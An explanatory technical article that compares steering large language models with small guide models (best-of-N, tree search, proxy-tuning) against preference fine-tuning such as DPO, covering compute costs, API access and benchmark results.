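The tests used different models, hardware and code, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Best-of-10 took 8.9 times as long as generating one response, and best-of-16 took 14 times as long. This is nearly as long as generating the candidates one at a time, so either the programs did that or their GPUs had little spare capacity. Better software could probably shorten these times, but it couldn't speed up a search as much when its rounds depend on each other.

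Adjusting next-token probabilities needs much less computation than search. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) runs the strong model and the guide once each per token, so a 7-billion-parameter guide adds 10% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. Proxy-tuning with two 7-billion-parameter models adds 20%, although its developers measured a larger slowdown because they ran the three models in turn.

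### Memory and shared text

A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. A pair of 7-billion-parameter guides adds 28 GB, and a GPT-2 pair adds 0.5 GB. Zhou and colleagues ran their 70-billion-parameter models on four A100 GPUs and the smaller ones on one. If the models don't fit, Ding and colleagues suggest storing weights with fewer bits or moving one model to the computer's ordinary memory, though generation is then slower.

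Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than steering. A standard set-up keeps about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages, or 1.1 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Many people who can run such a model therefore can't fully fine-tune it. Adapter methods train only a small set of added weights, so they need not much more than the 140 GB required to load the model, plus working space.

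Search also needs memory for its candidates. Llama-3-8B stores about 131 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, known as the key-value cache, so 128 responses of 384 tokens take up 6.4 GB. Candidates with the same opening can share its cache, which Qiu and colleagues point out is particularly useful for trees. Sharing also saves computation. With a 2,000-token prompt and 16 candidates, the model processes the prompt once instead of 16 times, which saves it from processing 30,000 tokens.

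### Searching through a company's API

A search that runs through a stateless API loses this advantage, because the API keeps no cache between calls. Suppose the prompt and the response are 500 tokens each. Best-of-N can send the prompt once if the API returns several responses per call. Beam search with 100-token chunks makes five calls for each partial response it keeps, sending a total of 3,500 tokens (500, 600, 700, 800 and 900). With 30-token chunks, it makes 17 calls and sends about 12,600 tokens. A provider that stores recently used prompts can reduce this overhead, but each call still adds delay.

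The access a method needs is often a bigger obstacle than the price:

| What the API must offer | Methods it makes possible |
| --- | --- |
| Complete responses | Best-of-N with a guide that reads the text |
| Continuation of a partly written response | Weak-to-strong search |
| Continuation, and the probability of the top token | Nudging |
| Continuation, and the probabilities of the likeliest tokens | ARGS, and approximate versions of CARDS and W2S-AlignTree |
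| The probability of every token at every step | Proxy-tuning and GenARM |

The papers that steered commercial models partway through a response used GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3.5 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, all from 2023 or earlier. Providers of current models may not allow the same access, and a provider can withdraw a feature. Best-of-N is the safest choice because it needs only finished text. Someone who runs a model with published weights has every kind of access in the table.

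### Data and engineering

Search still requires preference data unless a suitable guide already exists. Zhou and colleagues needed no new comparisons for AlpacaEval, but the preference pairs that trained their GPT-2 guides could also have trained the large model. Ding and colleagues argue that a weak guide can learn from data that is relatively easy to obtain, but their experiments don't test whether it needs fewer or cheaper comparisons than a large model would. The clear advantage of search is that the model to be trained is smaller.

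The operator of a search also has to keep up to three models running, convert text between vocabularies, and choose settings such as W, K and L again for each task. Zhou and colleagues say that training a value function from scratch can be as difficult as fine-tuning the large model, so they use a pair of models instead, one tuned and one untuned.

Training small models can be quick. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training Llama-2-7B with DPO on four A800 GPUs took 47 minutes for question answering and 2 hours 40 minutes for mathematics. Training Llama-3-8B with DPO to follow instructions took 4.5 hours on the same GPUs, or 18 GPU-hours.

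### When search overtakes training

The break-even point calculated here is illustrative, not a published result. DPO takes about 8 FLOPs per parameter for each training token: 2 to run the model being trained, 4 to calculate its updates and 2 to run the frozen starting model. A dataset with 60,000 pairs of 500-token responses contains 60 million tokens, so training takes about 480 million FLOPs per parameter.

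Ordinary generation takes 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token. A search with 16 candidates generates 15 extra tokens for each token it returns, which adds 30 FLOPs per parameter. This extra compute exceeds the 480 million FLOPs per parameter used in training after 16 million output tokens, or 32,000 responses of 500 tokens. A service that answers 1,000 requests a day would reach that number in about a month.

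This calculation leaves out prompts, scoring and any difference in quality. The next table changes some of the other assumptions, and every row after the first includes scoring by a pair of models, each a tenth of the strong model's size.

| Assumption | Responses before steering costs more than training |
| --- | --- |
| 16 candidates, no scoring cost | 32,000 |
| 16 candidates | 26,000 |
| 16 candidates, and the guide needs DPO training first | 24,000 |
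| 16 candidates, compared with training an adapter | 20,000 |
| 4 candidates | 126,000 |
| No search, only next-token mixing with the pair | 2.4 million |

Training an adapter reduces training compute only from 8 to 6 FLOPs per parameter and token, because the model still processes all of the text. Its main benefit is that it needs less memory. The number of candidates affects compute much more, and it takes a very long time for next-token mixing to use as much compute as training.

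*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method in which a model revises its responses using written feedback based on a reward model's scores. The paper reports that each query takes about 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, less than 0.01% of the compute used to train Llama-3.1-70B with DPO. It presents this as a practical advantage, but at 0.01% per query, 10,000 queries would use as much compute as the training run, and a popular service receives that many in a short time.

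Whether search or fine-tuning takes less compute depends on the number of responses per preference, not the total. Suppose 100 customers each want a different style and request 1,000 responses each. Fine-tuning the large model separately for each customer takes 48 billion FLOPs per parameter, while training 100 small guides and searching with 16 candidates takes 6.6 billion. If each customer requests 100,000 responses, search takes 187 billion and fine-tuning takes much less. Sharing one guide per attribute among all customers further reduces the compute needed for steering, while frequently changing the large model increases the compute needed for fine-tuning.

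Batching changes how much GPU time a search takes, but not the number of operations. On a GPU that serves one person at a time, the additional candidates use idle capacity, so the break-even point comes later than in the table. On a fully used GPU, every candidate displaces other work. Training also tends to use a GPU's arithmetic units more fully than generating text does, so the same number of FLOPs takes more GPU time in a search, and the break-even point comes earlier.

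### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

If search finds better responses but takes too much compute to repeat, a developer can train the model to write such responses directly. Qiu and colleagues cite two methods from 2024 that do this for best-of-N, BOND (Sessa and colleagues) and BoNBoN (Gui and colleagues). Both aim to make the model's single responses follow the same distribution as best-of-N's output.

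The target follows from the density in the first section. If u is the share of the model's responses that score lower than a given response, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by about

N · u^(N−1)

With N = 16, a response at the very top of the reward model's ranking becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and the probability of one at the median falls almost to zero. The target depends only on this ranking, so doubling all the rewards wouldn't change it.

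A simple version is to run best-of-N on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winners. For 60,000 prompts with 16 candidates of 500 tokens each, writing the candidates takes 960 million FLOPs per parameter and training on the winners takes another 180 million. Excluding scoring, this uses less total compute than running best-of-16 for every user after about 76,000 responses. Meta's developers fine-tuned both Llama 2 and Llama 3 on responses selected this way. Ding and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the strong model on the output of W2S-AlignTree as future work.

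Imitation is less flexible than search because the developer has to choose N and the guide before training. The model then learns the guide's errors along with its preferences. A developer who later finds a fault in the guide has to retrain the imitating model, whereas a search can use a new guide immediately.

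## How the results compare with fine-tuning

In a fair comparison, one copy of a strong model is fine-tuned on a set of preferences, while another copy stays frozen and is guided by a small model trained on the same preferences. The same judge grades both. Two of the search papers report this experiment, with gold reward models as judges, and search scored close to fine-tuning. But the texts were short and the tasks narrow, and fine-tuning often has a much larger lead on open-ended requests.

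### Search against DPO on short texts

Ding and colleagues trained five strong models with DPO and compared the results with those of W2S-AlignTree, their Monte Carlo tree search method. They don't name the task for this comparison, but the search scores match the ones they report for film reviews, where a pair of GPT-2 models guided the search. The table adds the paper's other film-review scores for the same models.

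| Strong model | No steering | Best-of-16 | Beam search | W2S-AlignTree | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.95 | 4.03 | 4.70 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.51 | 3.63 | 4.35 | 4.50 | 4.86 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.05 | 3.76 | 4.48 | 4.50 | 4.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.25 | 3.98 | 4.53 | 4.78 | 4.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.26 | 3.95 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 4.88 |

DPO scored higher than tree search on four of the five models. Tree search achieved 89% to 103% of DPO's gain over the unsteered model, while best-of-16 achieved 63% to 74%.

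The gaps are small partly because the scores are near a ceiling. The gold score is a sentiment classifier's log-odds that a review is positive, so 4.78 corresponds to a probability of 99.17% and 4.82 to 99.20%. The tuned GPT-2 alone scores 4.09, or 98.4%. If a 124-million-parameter model gets this close to certainty, the task is too easy for the results to show much about the difference between steering and tuning a model more than 60 times its size.

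The classifier also measures only tone, so text can score well without being a good review. Zhou and colleagues, who used the same classifier, print several continuations of a review that begins "While I don't consider myself". The directly tuned GPT-2 Large wrote a single sentence that called the film "very enjoyable" and scored 5.40. Weak-to-strong search produced a longer passage that praised a show's "unique style and style of storytelling" and scored 5.19.

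Summaries are a better test. Zhou and colleagues report that their search, guided by a pair of GPT-2 models, nearly matched direct fine-tuning on summaries. Ding and colleagues give no DPO scores for this task.

In both papers, the fine-tuned models might have done better with more carefully chosen training settings. Zhou and colleagues trained them for one epoch of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with the same settings as the small models, but settings that suit GPT-2 may not suit Llama-3-8B. Ding and colleagues used their training software's default pipeline and a single value of β, but reported the best of three settings for the search. DPO's lead of 0.04 on Llama-3-8B could therefore be an underestimate.

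The same gold reward model labelled the training pairs and graded the output. This makes both search and DPO look better than they would if people judged them, but it doesn't favour search over DPO, because both learned from the same labels. In Ding and colleagues' summary task, the gold model agreed with human choices only 72% of the time. A method can therefore score close to DPO and still differ from it on summaries that people would judge differently from the gold model.

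Proxy-tuning and nudging also came fairly close to tuned large models, on tests with correct answers.

### Search against the developers' own tuning

Zhou and colleagues didn't fine-tune the large models for AlpacaEval, because they couldn't reproduce the training of their published guides. For open-ended requests, the closest substitute is Ding and colleagues' results on OASST1. They steered four models before and after the developers' own tuning, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 pair as the guide. The scores below come from UltraRM-13B.

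| Model | Earlier version | Earlier version with search | Later version | Later version with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.05 | −1.02 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | −9.15 | −7.56 | −3.45 | −1.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | −9.56 | −8.49 | −3.89 | −3.29 |
| Tulu-2-7B | −6.48 | −4.37 | −4.80 | −3.39 |

For the first three models, the later version is the developer's chat model. Search achieved 55% of the gain from the developer's tuning for Qwen, 28% for Llama 3 and 19% for Llama 2. The comparison is uneven because the developers used far more data than the guide's pair could convey. But a user with access to both versions has to choose between search on the earlier one and the chat model, and the chat model is much better.

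Tulu is different because its earlier version already follows instructions, and the later one adds only DPO. Search on the earlier version scored higher than the DPO version without search. The lead of 0.43 on UltraRM-13B is unreliable, because the paper reports two scores for the DPO version without search, −4.80 in this experiment and −5.80 in another. The OASST1 reward model scores the DPO version at 0.52 in both experiments and search on the earlier version at 0.72. Search may therefore be able to replace the final round of preference training, but it can't replace the instruction tuning before it.

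### Adding search to a tuned model

A user can combine fine-tuning with search, as the last column of the table shows. Search improved all four of the later versions, and the OASST1 reward model's scores show the same result. In Zhou and colleagues' AlpacaEval tests, every model they steered was already tuned, and search still raised the length-controlled win rates by about 3 to 5 points.

The benefit of search depends on what the earlier tuning covered. Developers don't tune chat models to write cheerful film reviews, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores only 0.31 on that task. With search it scores 4.74, almost as high as the base Qwen model scores after DPO for the same task. Search adds less on ordinary requests because the chat model has already learned much of what the guide learned.

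The choice of guide also matters more. When Ding and colleagues replaced the Llama pair with the half-billion-parameter Qwen pair, the gain in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's UltraRM-13B score fell from 1.49 to 0.17.

### Training the strong model on the pair's score

A developer who has a tuned and untuned pair and can train the strong model has another option, which is to use the pair's score for training instead of search. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, do this with a squared loss. For each response y in a dataset, it is

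(γ · log(T(y)/S(y)) − log(t(y)/u(y)))² / length of y

where T is the strong model in training, S is its frozen starting point, and t and u are the small tuned and untuned models. The loss is zero when the strong model has changed the response's log-probability by 1/γ times as much as tuning changed it in the small model. Suppose tuning raised the small model's log-probability for a 200-token response by 2. With γ = 0.1, the value used for the main results, the strong model has to raise its own by 20. That is 0.1 per token, so each token becomes about 10% more likely on average.

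This is the same target as in steering, S · (t/u)^(1/γ), except that the loss leaves out the constant Z. The paper argues that Z will be close to 1 because training keeps T a valid probability distribution. But Z depends only on S, t, u and γ, which training doesn't change. The loss can still be useful, because the network only has to fit the responses in the dataset, and it generalises from those to others.

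Zhu and colleagues trained the small models with DPO on UltraFeedback, then compared their method with using DPO to train the strong model directly on the same data. Qwen2-1.5B guided the Qwen models, and Llama-3.2-1B guided the Llama model. GPT-4o mini judged the responses against those of older GPT-4 models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

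| Strong model | AlpacaEval: start | DPO | New method | Arena-Hard: start | DPO | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B after chat fine-tuning | 11.5% | 14.1% | 26.8% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 30.7% | 32.1% | 47.0% | 39.7% | 39.3% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.2% | 42.8% | 45.6% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 57.2% |

The new method beat DPO in every comparison, often by a wide margin. It needs pairs of responses to train the small model but not the strong one. Even when Zhu and colleagues trained the strong model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, only on responses that people or models had rejected, its Arena-Hard score rose from 34.4% to 40.3%, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Training on the preferred responses raised it to 45.2%. The useful information therefore comes mostly from the pair of small models.

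### Why a weak pair might beat direct training

Surprisingly, guiding the strong model with a small model's version of the preferences works better than training it on the preferences directly. One possible explanation is that DPO didn't change the strong model enough. Zhu and colleagues tested this by using the 7-billion-parameter model itself, before and after DPO, as the pair. With γ = 1, the method scored 10.9% on Arena-Hard, close to DPO's 11.2%. With γ = 0.1, which exaggerates the change DPO had made, it scored 15.3%. Exaggerating the change therefore helps, but it doesn't fully explain the 27.7% that the 1.5-billion-parameter pair achieved under the same judge.

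Poor tuning of the baseline doesn't explain it either, at least for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Zhu and colleagues tried six values of β for DPO, and every one left the model slightly worse than before. A model that its developer has already tuned well may gain little from training on UltraFeedback. SimPO, a preference-training method that needs no untuned reference model, did far more damage, cutting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 50.3% to 3.5% or less with both settings they tried. A guide trained with SimPO and used through the new loss raised the score from 50.3% to 52.6%. Direct training can clearly go wrong in ways that training through a small pair avoids, but a collapsed baseline doesn't show how well fine-tuning can work.

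Longer responses probably account for some of the gain. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's plain win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 20.0 points and its length-controlled win rate by 16.3, which suggests that the judge partly rewarded length. The Arena-Hard scores are plain win rates, so they don't correct for length. The second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, ranks the methods in the same order, but it comes from the same family as most of the models it graded and may share GPT-4o mini's bias toward long answers.

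It is also unclear why guides that DPO did not improve can still improve larger models. DPO lowered Llama-3.2-1B's Arena-Hard score from 12.6% to 11.2%, yet the difference between the model before and after DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 8.9 points. A half-billion-parameter Qwen pair, which DPO had not improved, still raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score to 45.0%. The change DPO makes to a small model may help a stronger model that can carry it out properly, or it may be a change of style that judges like in an otherwise competent answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the effect.

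Not every pair of tuned and untuned small models works. Using Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and its untuned version to train a larger untuned model raised the larger model's Arena-Hard score only from 7.7% to 9.3%. This fits the results on OASST1, where search with a similar pair couldn't make up for missing instruction tuning.

### Is the signal better used for training or for search?

Zhu and colleagues describe weak-to-strong search as related work, but their main experiments compare their new method only with training methods. On AlpacaEval, search raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate by 4.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter pair, and training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 8.4 points with a 1-billion-parameter pair. The larger gain suggests that training may work better, but the two papers' results can't establish this because the strong models, the guides and the judges all differ.

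Zhou and colleagues came closer to a matched test. In a preliminary experiment, they trained two larger models on film reviews with PPO, using the GPT-2 pair's implicit reward. Giving the reward every five tokens instead of once at the end sped up learning and raised the gold reward. Like the steered models, the trained models scored higher than the tuned GPT-2's 4.6. The paper doesn't compare the PPO results with search, though the same guide and task were available for both.

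Training with Zhu and colleagues' loss may handle a noisy guide better than search does. Search favours responses that the guide scores too highly, whereas their loss fits the model to the guide's scores on a fixed set of responses, where errors in both directions can partly cancel. PPO doesn't have this advantage, because it also optimises for high scores.

### Training on a weak model's labels

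A weak model can also replace people as a labeller. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small reward model on 30% of a dataset's human labels and had it label the other 70%. The strong model then trained on those labels with DPO, with each pair weighted by

2 · σ(score of preferred − score of rejected) − 1

A score difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a difference of 2 gives 0.76, so pairs that the labeller scores similarly get little weight. The labellers were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

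The next table compares this with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the response from the model before DPO.

| Training data | OPT-1.3B, human labels | OPT-1.3B, weak labels | Qwen2.5-7B, human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weak labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
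| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

Weak labels won seven of the eight comparisons. These are single runs, but a larger problem is that the models in the two columns competed against different opponents. Before DPO, each strong model was fine-tuned on the responses its labeller preferred. This fine-tuned version was both the starting point for DPO and the opponent, so a model with a worse starting point had an easier opponent to beat.

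Another reason for doubt is the paper's result for an earlier method by Tao and Li, which also uses weak labels but without the weights. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, its Qwen labeller agreed with people on only 52.6% of pairs. Yet a 14-billion-parameter model trained on its labels scored 81.4%, against 78.8% for one trained on human labels. If nearly random labels can do better than human ones, the measure is probably a poor guide to how well a model has learned what people prefer.

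The low agreement isn't evidence against using a tuned and an untuned model together as a guide. As Afzali and colleagues describe it, that labeller compared only the tuned model's probabilities, and Qiu and colleagues found that a score without the untuned model is close to useless. The small reward models agreed with people on 63% to 69% of pairs.

The advantage over human labels also shrank as the Qwen models grew. When both methods trained on the same 70% of the combined data, the advantage was 9.9 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 7.3 for 3 billion, 4.1 for 7 billion and 1.8 for 14 billion. The OPT models showed no such pattern. Afzali and colleagues' main experiments don't include search, although the same small reward models could have been used to select responses in best-of-N sampling.

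### Factual accuracy and other skills

Fine-tuning can make a model forget things, so a comparison should include more than preferences. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B-Instruct before and after training on the small pair's score:

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| CMMLU (general knowledge in Chinese) | 81.8 | 80.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.0 | 47.0 |
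| GSM-Plus (harder word problems) | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 77.9 | 77.9 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, the scores hardly changed, even though the guide was much worse at all of these tests. The strong model evidently picked up the guide's preferences without its gaps in knowledge. There are no matching scores for DPO, so the results don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have done more harm.

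There is less evidence on search. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether weak-to-strong search helps on tasks with correct answers, and Ding and colleagues graded only with reward models. Among other steering methods, emulated fine-tuning made answers more factual, but nudging sometimes made them less accurate.

All the strong models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long working before it answers. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A pair of small models tuned on chat preferences has had none of that training, so the near-ties on film reviews give no reason to expect that search could replace that training.
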